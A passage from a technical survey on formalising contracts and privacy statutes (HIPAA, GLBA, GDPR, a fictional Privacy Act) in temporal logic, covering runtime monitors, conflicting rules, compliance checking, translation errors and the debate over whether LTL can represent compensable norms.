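De Giacomo and colleagues compute the verdicts from the automaton. A mode is accepting if the run would satisfy the formula by stopping there. An accepting mode gets the verdict "satisfied for good" if it leads only to accepting modes, and "satisfied for now" otherwise. A non-accepting mode gets "violated for now" if it can still lead to an accepting mode, and "violated for good" if it cannot. An earlier monitoring technique already labelled automata this way, and De Giacomo and colleagues prove it correct.

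### Rules that become jointly impossible

Now add a third rule, that nobody may operate once the patient's cover has lapsed:

G(lapse → G ¬operate)

Suppose the surgeon bills in advance and the cover then lapses. The table gives the verdict on each rule separately and on all three together.

| After | ¬pay W operate | G(bill → F pay) | G(lapse → G ¬operate) | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the start | satisfied for now | satisfied for now | satisfied for now | satisfied for now |
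| bill | satisfied for now | violated for now | satisfied for now | violated for now |
| lapse | satisfied for now | violated for now | satisfied for now | violated for good |

After the lapse, the insurer must pay the bill, must not pay before an operation, and can expect no lawful operation. No continuation satisfies all three rules, although no single rule is irreparably broken. Any two of them are still compatible, so checking the rules one at a time or in pairs would miss the conflict. The conflict also exists on unending runs. A response constraint can therefore contribute to a breach that is provable at a definite moment, even if no observer could ever prove that constraint broken by itself.

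Rewriting alone does not detect the conflict. The outstanding conditions are ¬pay W operate, F pay and G ¬operate, and the rewriting rules return them unchanged as long as neither pay nor operate occurs. A simpler case is F a ∧ G ¬a, which no run satisfies but which rewriting leaves unchanged in every state without a. Bauer and Falcone state as a theorem that the verdict is still open whenever the remainder is neither "true" nor "false". The theorem fails for formulas like these unless the monitor also tests whether some run can satisfy the remainder.

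A combined automaton makes this test in advance. Each of its modes combines one mode from each separate automaton. The third rule has the modes "in force", "lapsed" and "breached", so there are 3 × 2 × 3 = 18 combinations. Those that contain a breach can merge into one, which leaves nine. In the combination "waiting, owing, lapsed", paying or operating leads to the breached mode, and any other event changes nothing. No accepting mode is reachable, so the verdict is "violated for good" as soon as the cover lapses and the run enters this combination.

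De Giacomo and colleagues illustrate such a conflict with ticket bookings. A customer who pays must later get a ticket (the response rule), and a customer can't both get a ticket and cancel. If a customer pays, accepts the company's regulations and then cancels, the monitors for the individual rules don't change their verdicts when the cancellation occurs, but the combined monitor immediately reports a permanent violation. The response rule's own monitor does so only when the run ends without a ticket.

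The combined monitor can also list the events that would make a breach unavoidable. If the cover lapses before anyone has billed or operated, the list contains "pay" and "operate", which individual rules exclude, and "bill", which only the rules in combination exclude. The surgeon then gets a warning before sending the bill, and software could use the same list to block an agent's tool call.

The verdict does not determine who is at fault. In the example, the surgeon billed early, which no rule prohibited, and the insurer has not yet done anything. The better remedy is to add ¬bill W operate to the contract. A bill can then be outstanding while payment must still wait for the operation only if the surgeon has broken the new rule, so the conflict cannot arise when everyone keeps to the contract.

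A simple consistency check on the original contract would not have revealed the need for this change, because a run with no events satisfies all three rules. The designer has to search the combined automaton for modes in which the rules together are "violated for good" even though no single rule is.

For a finished run, Fionda and colleagues describe two kinds of explanation. The first is a set of observations that guarantees the breach whatever else happened and contains no superfluous observations. For the two-state run "bill, lapse", one such set consists of the bill and the lack of an operation in state 0, and the lapse in state 1. Another consists of the bill in state 0 and the lack of a payment in both states. The first set is more useful to someone who wants to know why the insurer did not pay.

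The second kind is a smallest set of observations whose change would have avoided the breach. Leaving out the bill would have been enough, and so would adding an operation in state 0 and a payment in state 1.

### The cost of checking

De Giacomo and Vardi explain that deciding whether any run satisfies an LTLf formula is PSPACE-complete, as it is for ordinary LTL. All known algorithms can take exponential time in the length of the formula. Fionda and colleagues note that the problem becomes NP-complete if the length of the run has a fixed limit. This version is still hard in the worst case, but solvers often handle it well in practice.

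Building an automaton can take more computation. The construction by De Giacomo and colleagues produces up to exponentially many modes, and the same event may lead from one mode to several possible next modes. A monitor that follows a single mode needs a deterministic automaton, which has exactly one next mode for each event. Making an automaton with n modes deterministic can produce up to 2ⁿ modes, so the worst case is doubly exponential.

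De Giacomo et al. (2020), in *Pure-past Linear Temporal and Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces*, show that writing a rule so that it refers only to the past, for example "every payment so far came with or after an operation", saves one exponential in computing the deterministic automaton. The rule's author has to write it that way from the start, because translating between past and future forms also takes a lot of computation.

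The rules people write are usually far from the worst case. Bauer and colleagues built monitors for the LTL formulas in the collection behind the pattern catalogue, and almost all had fewer than 100 modes and transitions in total. But each monitor covered only one formula. A combined automaton for ten rules with three modes each can have 3¹⁰ = 59,049 modes, and one for twenty such rules can have about 3.5 billion. Many combinations merge or never occur, as in the insurance example, but the combined automaton for a long contract may still be too large to build in full.

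De Giacomo and colleagues' plug-in for the process-mining program ProM reduces the work by analysing during monitoring, instead of beforehand, which modes are reachable. Another option is to keep the separate monitors and test after each event whether some run satisfies all the remainders together. This avoids storing the combined automaton, but each event may require a PSPACE-complete check, whereas a finished automaton needs only one table lookup per event.

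When the rules conflict, an unsatisfiable core can identify which ones cause the conflict. A core is a set of conditions that no run can satisfy together, and Fionda and colleagues cite several papers from 2024 to 2026 on computing cores for LTLf. In a contract with fifty clauses, a minimal core of the remainders after the lapse would contain only three conditions: pay the bill, do not pay before an operation, and do not operate.

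## Encoding statutes and contracts

The monitors described so far take a formula as input. For a statute or contract, someone must first translate the text into a formula, and the text often allows several formulas that give different results for who is in breach.

### "When paid" and "if paid"

In many construction contracts, the main contractor promises to pay a subcontractor after the building's owner has paid the contractor. Suppose the subcontractor finishes its work and the owner then goes bankrupt without paying. Whether the contractor still owes the money depends on how one reads the clause.

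On the timing reading ("pay when paid"), the clause affects only the date on which the debt falls due. The contractor owes the money because the subcontractor has done the work, so the rule is a response constraint:

G(finished → F paid)

On the conditional reading ("pay if paid"), there is no debt until the owner pays. This is a precedence constraint, and the thing that has to wait is the commitment:

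¬C(contractor, subcontractor, paid) W ownerpaid

The contractor owes the money on both readings once the owner has paid. The table gives the result for each possible course of events after the subcontractor has finished.

| What happens | Timing reading | Conditional reading |
|---|---|---|
| the owner pays, then the contractor pays | no breach | no breach |
| the owner pays, the contractor never does | breach | breach |
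| neither ever pays | breach | no breach |
| the contractor pays, the owner never does | no breach | no breach |

The formula uses the commitment instead of the payment because of the last case. Under ¬paid W ownerpaid, a contractor that paid early out of its own funds would be in breach, even though the subcontractor would be unlikely to object.

A leading American decision is *Thos. J. Dyer Co. v. Bishop International Engineering Co.* (1962). The subcontract provided that no part of the price was due until five days after the owner had paid the contractor, and the owner became insolvent. Taken literally, "not due until" is a precedence constraint with a weak until. The Sixth Circuit Court of Appeals nevertheless read the clause as governing only the timing of payment and ruled for the subcontractor. It reasoned that the contractor normally bears the risk of the owner's insolvency, and that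 parties who want to shift this risk must do so expressly.

In the court's view, the clause postponed payment for a reasonable time. If r is a reasonable number of days, and the owner pays only for finished work, the rule becomes

G(finished → F≤r paid) ∧ G(ownerpaid → F≤5 paid).

The contractor must pay by whichever deadline comes first. A court can decide after the event what r should have been, but a monitor needs its value in advance.

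Even a contract's express wording may not determine the parties' duties. In *Wm. R. Clarke Corp. v. Safeco Insurance Co.* (1997), the Supreme Court of California refused to enforce a pay-if-paid clause because it indirectly waived the subcontractors' statutory right to a lien on the property. A formula that accurately encoded such a clause would therefore misstate the parties' duties.

### An investment directive in 2CL

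Marengo encodes part of the EU's 2004 Markets in Financial Instruments Directive (MiFID), which a successor has since replaced. The part concerns banks that sell investments away from their premises through intermediaries. Marengo first condenses it into seven principles, such as identifying the client and verifying the order, and then formalises those, and so starts interpreting the text before writing any formulas.

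The sale already had a protocol. The intermediary starts out with the commitment C(intermediary, investor, invested), a promise to find the investor a good investment. It proposes a product, which the investor rejects or orders, and the bank countersigns the contract and sends it. MiFID adds five constraints, given here with slightly shortened names:

| Requirement | 2CL constraint |
|---|---|
| Identify the investor and supply the required documents | C(intermediary, investor, invested) response (identified ∧ documented) |
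| Classify the investor before promising a proposal | classified before C(intermediary, investor, proposed) |
| Evaluate a product before proposing it | evaluated before proposed |
| Do not propose an unsuitable product | discarded not co-exist proposed |
| Check the order before countersigning | verified before countersigned |

The first constraint is a response, so on its own it would let the intermediary identify the investor after the sale. The model prevents this because its definition of an evaluation requires the intermediary to have already identified the investor, and the third constraint puts the evaluation before the proposal. Without the definitions of the actions, the five constraints don't guarantee this order.

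Two constraints encode the directive's central requirement, that the product suit the client, but they don't fully capture it. "Evaluated" becomes true whatever the result of the evaluation. An intermediary that finds a product unsuitable is supposed to discard it, but no constraint requires this, so an intermediary that proposes the product without discarding it still satisfies all five constraints.

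As a side effect of the fourth constraint, once the intermediary has discarded one product, it can never lawfully propose another in the same run, because "discarded" and "proposed" do not specify which product they refer to. Marengo handles this by treating the search for a second product as a new interaction.

*Engineering Commitment-based Business Protocols with the 2CL Methodology* (Baldoni, Baroglio and colleagues, 2016) uses the term "grafting" for adding a regulation to an existing protocol in this way. MiFID does not define what a sale is, so a sale that breaks its rules is still valid and the client owns the product, but the intermediary risks a sanction. Marengo cites rulings by Italy's Supreme Court that a client who has lost money can claim compensation and, in the most serious cases, cancellation of the contract with the intermediary. The seller of the product keeps the money.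 A model that made the unlawful sale impossible could not represent any of these consequences.

Marengo's software generates the possible runs of the combined protocol and labels the states where a constraint is broken or still pending. Most of the illegal runs began when the intermediary made a proposal before evaluating the product or after discarding it. Adding two preconditions to the proposal, that the product has been evaluated and has not been discarded, removed some of these violations and shrank the graph enough to fit on a page. Whether a bank should do the same depends on the cost of changing the software its intermediaries use.

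### Privacy statutes as norms of transmission

Privacy statutes raise a different problem because they regulate the same act, sending information, through many separate clauses. The usual starting point is contextual integrity, a theory of privacy by the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum. Datta, Blocki and colleagues explain in *Understanding and Protecting Privacy* that, under this theory, whether a flow of information is appropriate depends on the roles of the sender, the recipient and the person the information is about, the type of information, and the principle under which it is sent, such as consent or confidentiality.

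Barth, Datta and colleagues (2006), in *Privacy and Contextual Integrity*, expressed parts of the theory of contextual integrity in temporal logic and applied it to notions found in American privacy statutes, including HIPAA, which covers health information, and the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act (GLBA), which covers financial information. DeYoung, Garg and colleagues (2010), in *Experiences in the Logical Specification of the HIPAA and GLBA Privacy Laws*, later formalised all the parts of both statutes that deal with transmitting information. Their formalisation runs to about 120 pages, including the legal text and explanations.

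Both projects sort clauses into positive norms, which allow a transmission if some condition holds, and negative norms, which allow it only if some condition holds. A transmission is lawful if it satisfies at least one positive norm and every negative norm. For a sender p, a recipient q and a message m, the whole statute then has the form

G ∀p, q, m (send(p, q, m) → maysend(p, q, m)),

where maysend stands for (P₁ ∨ … ∨ Pₖ) ∧ N₁ ∧ … ∧ Nₙ, with the P's as positive norms and the N's as negative ones.

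HIPAA contains positive norms, such as the one allowing disclosures for treatment, and negative norms, such as the one requiring the patient's authorisation to disclose psychotherapy notes. A psychiatrist who sends these notes without authorisation to another doctor for treatment satisfies the positive norm but violates the negative one, so the disclosure is unlawful unless an exception applies. An exception to a negative norm adds another way to satisfy it, while an exception to a positive norm adds a further condition, such as the requirement that a hospital reporting suspected domestic violence inform the victim.

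The structure also makes a disclosure unlawful if no clause mentions it, because such a disclosure satisfies no positive norm. This reverses the usual default, which the precedence and response constraints of the earlier sections follow, that anything that no constraint excludes is acceptable.

Three clauses show how the timing gets into the formulas.

Datta (2018), in *Understanding Privacy and Contextual Integrity*, gives a GLBA rule that a financial institution must notify consumers if it shares their information with unaffiliated companies, but may do so before or after sharing. With "share" and "notify" as events, this is

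G(share → (O notify ∨ F notify)),

the form for a duty that someone can perform in advance. As with other uses of F, the rule needs a deadline to be enforceable.

Another GLBA clause requires the institution to give consumers the opportunity to opt out before it first discloses their information. DeYoung and colleagues read this to mean that the consumer got the opportunity at some past time and has not used it since. A direct translation is G(share → (¬optout S offer)). But the run "offer, optout, offer, share" satisfies that formula, so an institution could cancel an opt-out by repeating its offer and waiting for the consumer to overlook it. If an opt-out should last until the consumer revokes it, a better version is

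G(share → O≥30 offer) ∧ G(optout → (¬share W revoke)).

O≥30 means "at least 30 days ago". DeYoung and colleagues point out that an offer made a moment before the disclosure cannot count, because the consumer would have no time to reply. The clause does not specify a number of days, so 30 is an example.

The third clause comes from HIPAA. A hospital may list a patient in its directory without first offering an opt-out if the offer is impracticable, for instance because the patient is in a coma. It must then inform the patient when this becomes practicable. G(list → F inform) is wrong in both directions: it puts the hospital in breach if the patient never wakes up, and lets it wait for years if the patient does. If "when" means "as soon as", the formula is

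G(list → (¬practicable W (practicable ∧ inform))).

This version is a safety property because a breach is proven at the first state in which the hospital fails to inform the patient when it is practicable to do so.

One GLBA clause is recursive. A company that receives financial data from a bank may pass it to a third company only if the bank could lawfully have sent it there directly. Whether one transmission is lawful therefore depends on whether another would be, so the predicate maysend appears in its own definition. To handle such definitions, DeYoung and colleagues added fixed-point operators, which ordinary LTL lacks, to their logic.

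### Whose consent?

The norms above contain variables such as p, q and m. To see what goes wrong without them, suppose a hospital may disclose a patient's record only after the patient has consented. The LTL version is

¬disclose W consent.

If Alice consents and the hospital then discloses Bob's record, the run satisfies the formula, because consent came before disclosure and the formula cannot specify whose consent or whose record is involved.

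For insurance claims, the remedy was to give each claim its own propositions, which works for a short, fixed list. But consent usually covers a particular patient, recipient and purpose. A hospital with 10,000 patients, 20 possible recipients and five purposes would need a million copies of the formula, and 100 more for each new patient.

First-order temporal logic replaces propositions with predicates that take arguments, such as consent(Alice), and adds the quantifiers ∀ ("for all") and ∃ ("there exists"). Metric first-order temporal logic (MFOTL) also has the time limits of metric temporal logic. A state in MFOTL is like a small database with a timestamp, which lists the values for which each predicate holds at that moment. Hublet, Kvamme and Krstić (2024), in *Towards an Enforceable GDPR Specification*, use it for the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Their introductory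 example is the policy that consent must precede any use of personal data:

G ∀a, d, u, p (uses(a, d, u, p) → O consent(u, a, p))

Whenever an application a uses a data item d belonging to user u for purpose p, u must have consented to a's use of data for p. The variable u refers to the same person on both sides of the implication, so Alice's consent does not cover the use of Bob's data.

The choice of predicate arguments determines what a user's consent covers. The predicate "consent" has no argument for the data item d, so a user who consents to advertising consents to the use of every item for advertising, including a date of birth. The purposes must match exactly, so consent to "marketing" does not cover "email marketing" unless another rule makes email marketing a kind of marketing. DeYoung and colleagues include such a hierarchy of purposes, in which a blood test counts as treatment.

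As an encoding of the GDPR, the example would be too lenient, because people can withdraw consent but O consent stays true forever once they have given it. To account for withdrawal, the part after the arrow should be ¬withdraw(u, a, p) S consent(u, a, p). The example would also be too strict, because the regulation permits some uses without consent, such as to perform a contract with the person. Each of these uses needs its own disjunct after the arrow.

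Variables also make some checks harder. A program can, in principle, decide for every LTL formula whether some run satisfies it, but this is undecidable in general for MFOTL. Checking a log is easier because the program only has to evaluate the formula on one recorded run.

### Seventy-two hours

Article 33 of the GDPR requires an organisation that controls personal data to report a data breach to the supervisory authority. A first attempt at a formula, with b standing for a breach and time in hours, is

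G ∀b (aware(b) → F≤72 notified(b)).

The 72 hours start when the controller becomes aware of the breach, so a company that discovers a theft of data after six months still has 72 hours to report it. A monitor therefore needs a record of when the company found out. The variable b ensures that a report about one breach does not count for another.

The article makes an exception for breaches that are unlikely to put people's rights and freedoms at risk. Adding a fact "risky" to the left side gives

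G ∀b ((aware(b) ∧ risky(b)) → F≤72 notified(b)).

Suppose a thief steals an encrypted laptop and obtains the password two weeks later. If "aware", "risky" and "notified" are lasting facts, the company has 72 hours under the formula from the moment the risk arises. If "aware" were a momentary event, the left side of the formula would be false when it occurred, because the risk had not yet arisen, and the company would never have to report the theft.

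The 72-hour limit itself applies only "where feasible", and a later report must include the reasons for the delay. A late report with good reasons can therefore be lawful. With "infeasible(b)" for the judgement that 72 hours were not enough, and "explained(b)" for a report that gives reasons, the part after the arrow becomes

F≤72 notified(b) ∨ (infeasible(b) ∧ F(notified(b) ∧ explained(b))).

The second alternative has no deadline. The article's requirement that the controller report "without undue delay" should fill this gap. This requirement applies to early reports too, so a company that has all the facts after one hour but reports after 71 hours may still be in breach. No formula can define "undue". A system can include it as a fact for a person to decide, or replace it with a stricter internal deadline, such as 24 hours for simple cases.

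### Monitoring and enforcement

Terms such as "infeasible" and "undue" limit how much of a statute software can check. Another HIPAA clause lets a hospital tell the police about a death if it suspects a crime, but a message log doesn't record that suspicion. DeYoung and colleagues estimated that 12 of the 15 GLBA clauses they had formalised (80%) and 47 of the 84 HIPAA clauses (56%) could be enforced with little or no auditing of individual transmissions. They call these results preliminary.

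Datta and colleagues handle the remaining clauses with an algorithm for incomplete logs, in which a condition may be true, false or unknown. It checks as much of the policy as the log allows and returns the rest as a shorter policy, much like the rewriting method for LTL. Some of the leftover conditions can be checked as the log grows. A human auditor assesses the others, which concern beliefs and purposes. The algorithm covered the entire HIPAA Privacy Rule, although the test logs were simulated.

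Hublet and colleagues want to prevent violations instead of finding them afterwards. Their enforcer is a program that observes a system's actions and can instruct it to suppress some and cause others. The consent policy is enforceable if the system checks with the enforcer before each use of data, since the enforcer can then block that use. For the 72-hour rule, the enforcer must be able to send the report itself, because it cannot stop the deadline from passing.

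An enforcer is transparent if it intervenes only when the policy would otherwise be violated. A transparent enforcer would therefore wait until the last moment to send the report, which meets the 72-hour limit but is hard to reconcile with the requirement to report "without undue delay".

For their case study, Hublet and colleagues started from DAPRECO, a formalisation of the GDPR with over 900 formulas that reportedly covers most of the regulation except Articles 51 to 76. While converting some of its provisions to MFOTL, they found a number of inaccuracies, which they attribute partly to the logic and method behind DAPRECO. They recommend that a technical expert and a legal expert write each formula together, but no legal expert took part in their own study, so their corrections still need legal review.

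They mention earlier work by Arfelt and others, who monitored the rights of data subjects in industrial logs, and their own work enforcing similar GDPR rules in web applications. The largest effort they describe checked several million log entries from the Internet Computer, a distributed computing platform, against temporal policies with over 1,000 binary operators. That effort did not involve law, and they knew of no study on that scale with legal provisions. The tools can apparently handle large logs and long formulas, so the bottleneck is probably translating legal text into formulas.

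### Checking requirements against a law

A company can also look for violations before it has a system to monitor. In *Early Verification of Legal Compliance via Bounded Satisfiability Checking*, Feng, Marsso and colleagues (2022) write both the system's requirements and the legal rule in MFOTL. Their checker then searches for a run that satisfies all the requirements but violates the rule. If such a run exists, a system could meet its specification and still break the law.

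Their running example is a section of Ontario's health privacy act, under which nobody should access health information that is inaccurate or out of date. They formalise this as a rule about values: whenever someone reads a value v from a record, v must be the value most recently collected or entered as an update. The rule captures "up to date" better than "accurate", because if a nurse initially enters the wrong blood type, every later access to that value still satisfies the formula.

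The imaginary data centre in the example has three requirements:

- Nobody may read a record until 360 hours after its collection.
- Nobody may update a record within 168 hours of its collection or last update.
- Nobody may read a value unless someone collected or entered it within the last 168 hours.

The second and third seem to exclude outdated values, because a value becomes unreadable before anyone may replace it. The checker nevertheless found a violation. The centre can collect the same data again, and the waiting period for updates does not apply to a new collection. The following run has this loophole:

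| Hour | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 | the centre collects the value 5 |
| 300 | a clerk updates it to 7 |
| 350 | the centre collects the data again and gets 9 |
| 400 | a doctor reads 7 |

The doctor's access meets all three requirements, since the data was first collected 400 hours ago and updated only 100 hours ago. But the value has been out of date since hour 350. After Feng and colleagues added a fourth requirement that prohibits collecting the same data twice, the rule held.

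Because the general problem is undecidable, the checker limits the number of data actions in a run. It always finds a violation within that limit if one exists, but if it finds none, a longer run might still contain one. Feng and colleagues evaluated it on 24 properties in five case studies from healthcare, business administration, banking and aviation. The method applies equally to contracts. A party can encode the clauses as requirements, state the property it wants guaranteed, and search for a run that complies with the contract but violates that property.

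### How often people get the formula wrong

Specialists wrote the formulas in all these examples. In *Little Tricky Logic*, Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022) tested how well people who have learned LTL can use it. A first round with 90 students produced candidate questions. In three further rounds, participants translated English into LTL and LTL into English, and judged whether a given run satisfies a formula. The table gives the share of wrong translations.

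| Round | Participants | English to LTL | LTL to English |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 57 students | 47% | 23% |
| 3 | 29 researchers | 28% | 15% |
| 4 | 11 students, thinking aloud | 47% | 24% |

The students had taken an applied logic course at an American university. The researchers had all encountered LTL before, and most worked at least partly in formal methods. The sentences were short and described three coloured lights or, in the last round, a locomotive's engine, door and headlight. Statutes are longer and more ambiguous, so error rates for legal texts could well be higher.

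When translating into LTL, participants most often made mistakes with the operator G, usually by leaving it out. This happened in 64 of the 398 answers. Other participants added an extra operator. For example, the formula (G red) U ¬red rules out every run in which the light is red in state 0, because the light would then have to stay red forever and also stop being red.

Four of the researchers' errors involved a subtler assumption about F. One task was to write a formula that makes the red light come on in exactly one state. A typical wrong answer was F(red ∧ X G ¬red). This formula also holds if the light comes on five times, because F can refer to the last of them. Those who wrote it seem to have assumed that F refers to the first time the light comes on. In a contract, the same mistake would turn "the insurer pays exactly once" into "the insurer eventually stops paying". A correct version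 is ¬red U (red ∧ X G ¬red).

About half of the students in the second round and a few of the researchers misread the strong until in formulas as the weak until. A reviewer who made the same mistake would approve ¬paid U operated for the insurer's payment rule, which needs the weak until.

Some of the errors came from the wording of the questions and from the notation. In the second round, 18 answers were correct under another sensible reading of the English, such as taking "will turn on" to require a change from off to on. After Greenman and colleagues reworded the questions, only one such answer appeared. The students' version of LTL also used the word "after" for the operator X, and some students wrote it between two events, as in ordinary English. The last round used "next_state" instead.

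Participants also had no software to show them what their formulas allowed. Such software would have caught some of the mistakes. Judging runs seems easier than translating. The researchers made four identifiable errors in 116 judgements, although the questions may simply have been less difficult. A lawyer reviewing a formula written by a colleague or a language model may therefore do better to sort short runs into lawful and unlawful than to read the formula.

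A follow-up, *Misconceptions in Finite-Trace and Infinite-Trace Linear Temporal Logic* (2024), collected five more sets of survey data, on both LTLf and ordinary LTL. It again found mistakes even among experts, including kinds the first study had not identified.

Ready-made patterns are another way to reduce errors. Dwyer and colleagues had left open whether their catalogue helps people. Christoph Czepa, Uwe Zdun and colleagues tested this in a controlled experiment with more than 200 participants, who worked with compliance rules written in LTL, in the specification patterns or in a language for processing events. The participants found the rules easiest to understand as patterns. Someone who uses a pattern doesn't have to nest operators or remember to include the G, but still has to choose the right pattern. The parties in the Dyer case disagreed about that choice.

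## Violation, compensation and permission

Suppose an insurer pays twice before anyone has operated. The first payment makes G(pay → O operate) false at state 0. The second doesn't change the formula's truth value, but it is still a second breach, because the norm remains in force after the first. Can a formula that is simply true or false of a run represent such a norm?

LTL can identify each breach of a rule that stands alone. The condition pay ∧ ¬O operate, evaluated in each state, is true at both early payments and nowhere else, so a monitor can count the breaches. Difficulty arises when one rule depends on the status of another, for instance when it applies only to people who have broken the other rule, or exempts people whom the other rule permits to act. Governatori's argument against LTL in *Thou Shalt is not You Will* rests on such cases.

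### A fictional Privacy Act

His example is an invented statute based on Australian privacy law:

- **Section 1.** Nobody may collect personal information without a court order authorising it.
- **Section 2.** Someone who has collected personal information illegally has a defence if they destroy it before accessing it.
- **Section 3.** Nobody may collect medical information unless they are permitted to collect personal information.

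The act defines personal and medical information so that they do not overlap.

Suppose a company without a court order collects personal and medical information at the same time, then destroys the personal information unread. Section 2 excuses the collection of the personal information, but the company needed that excuse only because it had no permission to collect it. The ban in Section 3 therefore applied, and collecting the medical information was illegal. Governatori put the case to about a dozen legal professionals, including corporate counsel, high court judges and law professors, and they all agreed without hesitation. He calls this a "pseudo empirical validation" because only a court or another body with the power to interpret such an act could settle the question. His critics also accept the legal answer.

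Section 2 creates what Governatori calls a compensatory obligation, which arises from the violation of another obligation and makes up for it. Deontic logicians have long studied a broader class, contrary-to-duty obligations, which apply when somebody does the opposite of what a duty requires. They usually take the form "you must not collect; if you collect, you must destroy". This form would be wrong for the Privacy Act, where the duty to destroy has to be triggered by a violation, not just by the act of collecting. Otherwise, a company with a court order would have to destroy information that it had collected lawfully.

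To translate the act, Governatori needs temporal counterparts for "forbidden" and "permitted". He treats a ban as a maintenance obligation, so the ban on collecting personal information becomes G ¬personal. Deontic logic usually defines "permitted" as "not forbidden", so permission to collect it becomes ¬G ¬personal, which is equivalent to F personal.

A violated ban would then be G ¬personal ∧ personal, which is never true. Governatori therefore adds an operator for compensation. The formula a ⊗ b is true if a holds in every state from now on, or if a fails in some state and b holds then or later. He also makes the ban conditional on there being no court order, so that the exception does not contradict it. The result is four formulas:

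- N1: ¬order → (¬personal ⊗ destroy)
- N2: order → F personal
- N3: G ¬personal → G ¬medical
- N4: F personal → F medical

The disputed run contains no court order. The company collects both kinds of information in state 1 and destroys the personal information in state 2. At state 0, N1 is true because the destruction follows the collection, and N2 is true because there is no order. N3 is true because G ¬personal is false, and N4 is true because the company collects medical information. All four are also true in every later state, so the run counts as compliant, although the company collected the medical information illegally.

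The fault is in N3. G ¬personal is false if the ban on collecting personal information is not in force, but also if somebody breaks that ban, so a company that breaks it is no longer bound by the other ban.

### The reply

Alechina, Dastani and Logan (2016) argue in *Expressibility of Norms in Temporal Logic* that the fault lies in the translation, not in the logic. The translation wrongly treats "permitted" as "will eventually happen". As translated, N2 requires anyone with a court order to collect personal information, and N4 requires anyone who collects personal information to also collect medical information.

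They propose three formulas that sort runs into classes. The first is slightly simplified here.

- Fully compliant: G(order ∨ (¬personal ∧ ¬medical))
- Weakly compliant: F(¬order ∧ personal) ∧ G((¬order ∧ personal) → F destroy) ∧ G(¬order → ¬medical)
- Violating: F(¬order ∧ (medical ∨ (personal ∧ ¬F destroy)))

A weakly compliant run contains at least one illegal collection of personal information, and a destruction makes up for each. Alechina and colleagues state without proof that every run belongs to exactly one class. To check this, write p for ¬order ∧ personal and m for ¬order ∧ medical. A run is violating if F m or F(p ∧ ¬F destroy) is true, so it is not violating exactly when

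G ¬m ∧ G(p → F destroy).

If p holds somewhere on such a run, the run meets the definition of weak compliance. If p never holds, the part about destruction is true automatically, which leaves G ¬m ∧ G ¬p, the definition of full compliance. No run can be in both classes, because weak compliance requires p to hold somewhere and full compliance rules that out.

In the disputed run, m is true at state 1, so the lawyers were right that the run is violating. Governatori himself describes the same legal position. The table compares the two translations on this run and five others.

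| Court order | What the company does | Legal position | N1–N4 | Class in the reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | nothing | compliant | satisfied | fully compliant |
| always | nothing | compliant | not satisfied | fully compliant |
| always | collects personal information | compliant | not satisfied | fully compliant |
| none | collects personal information, destroys it | compensated | not satisfied | weakly compliant |
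| none | collects both, destroys the personal information | violation | satisfied | violating |
| none | collects personal information, keeps it | violation | not satisfied | violating |

N1–N4 give the wrong result in four of the six cases. A company that illegally collects personal information and destroys it fails N4, but would satisfy all four formulas if it had also collected medical information illegally. Governatori noticed that N3 and N4 together make F personal and F medical equivalent, and called this harmless for his purpose. But this equivalence is why the formulas reject the third and fourth runs, which he regards as legal. The example is good evidence that his translation is flawed, but very little evidence against LTL.

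The formulas in the reply also need refining before use. Alechina and colleagues mention that "destroy" should mean that nobody accesses the information before its destruction, and that a real act would set a time limit. Replacing F destroy with ¬access U destroy meets the first requirement. The runs still fall into exactly three classes, because the proof works for any condition in place of F destroy. The change also lets a monitor report a failed defence as soon as somebody opens the file, whereas no finite log can refute F destroy.

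Governatori also suspects a deeper cause that would affect other logics, including standard deontic logic. After a violation is compensated, the situation is still legal, though less than ideal. If "permitted" means "true in at least one legal situation", the violation becomes permitted. The two grades of compliance in the reply suggest a solution, which is to count an act as permitted only if it occurs in some fully compliant run. Collecting personal information without an order would then not be permitted, because it occurs in no such run.

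### Who does the legal reasoning

Before the reply, Governatori had conceded that some LTL encoding of the act could exist, since one could list all the lawful runs and construct formulas that fit them. He considers this useless because a human must first work out which norms apply and which runs break them, and because checking a system against formulas derived from its own lawful runs always gives a positive result.

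The second objection does not apply to the reply, because the reply's formulas come from the act and not from any company's system. A check against them can therefore fail, as it does for the disputed run.

The first objection is partly right. The act never states that collecting medical information requires a court order. Section 3 refers to whoever may collect personal information, and Section 1 specifies who that is. Alechina and colleagues combined the two sections and wrote the result, G(¬order → ¬medical), into their formulas.

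The formulas are hard to update when the law changes. Suppose parliament amends Section 1 to allow the collection of personal information with the person's consent. The wording of Section 3 stays the same, but people with consent may now collect medical information too. In the three formulas, "order" has to become "order ∨ consent" in five places, including the parts that come from Section 3. An editor who changed only the parts about personal information would leave in place a ban on collecting medical information with consent, which the act no longer contains.

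Definitions reduce this work. Let "maypersonal" be true exactly when there is a court order, and "maymedical" be true exactly when "maypersonal" is. If the formulas use these propositions, the amendment changes only the definition of "maypersonal". DeYoung and colleagues used a defined predicate, maysend, in a similar way in their encoding of HIPAA. The definitions also avoid the fault in N3, because breaking the ban does not make "maypersonal" true. However, if parliament put the new exception in a separate Section 4, somebody would still have to notice that it affects Section 1 and edit the definition there.

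The two sides still disagree. Governatori and Hashmi (2015), in *No Time for Compliance*, applied the argument to checking business processes. Alechina, Logan and Dastani repeated their reply in a survey in Journal of Applied Logics' *Normative Multi-Agent Systems* (2018). The abstract of a talk from 2017 or later, ACSW's *Professor Guido Governatori*, repeats the claim that temporal logic is unsuitable for real norms. Each position is defensible for a different task. An auditor who wants to sort finished runs can use the three formulas, while someone who maintains a large statute in software needs a representation that keeps the statute's sections separate.

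### Violation propositions, repairs and sanctions

One alternative is to record violations as facts. The survey traces the idea to the logicians Anderson and Kanger, who interpreted "b is obligatory" as "¬b necessarily implies a violation". In its library example, keeping a book past its due date counts as violation 1, which leads to a fine. In the Privacy Act, p and m would be separate violations. Destroying the personal information compensates for p but has no effect on m, so the illegal medical collection remains an uncompensated violation.

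Alechina, Dastani and Logan, in *Reasoning about Normative Update*, use this approach for duties with deadlines. A norm consists of a trigger a, a required or prohibited condition b, a deadline d and a sanction. For an obligation, the violation occurs in a state where

d ∧ ¬b ∧ (a ∨ Y((¬b ∧ ¬d) S (a ∧ ¬b ∧ ¬d))).

This means that the deadline has arrived, b does not hold, and the duty either arises now or arose earlier and has been open since. The paper's own formula lacks Y, the operator for "in the previous state", which the later survey adds. Without Y, the part with S requires ¬d in the same state where d holds, so the formula detects a breach only if the duty arises at the moment of the deadline.

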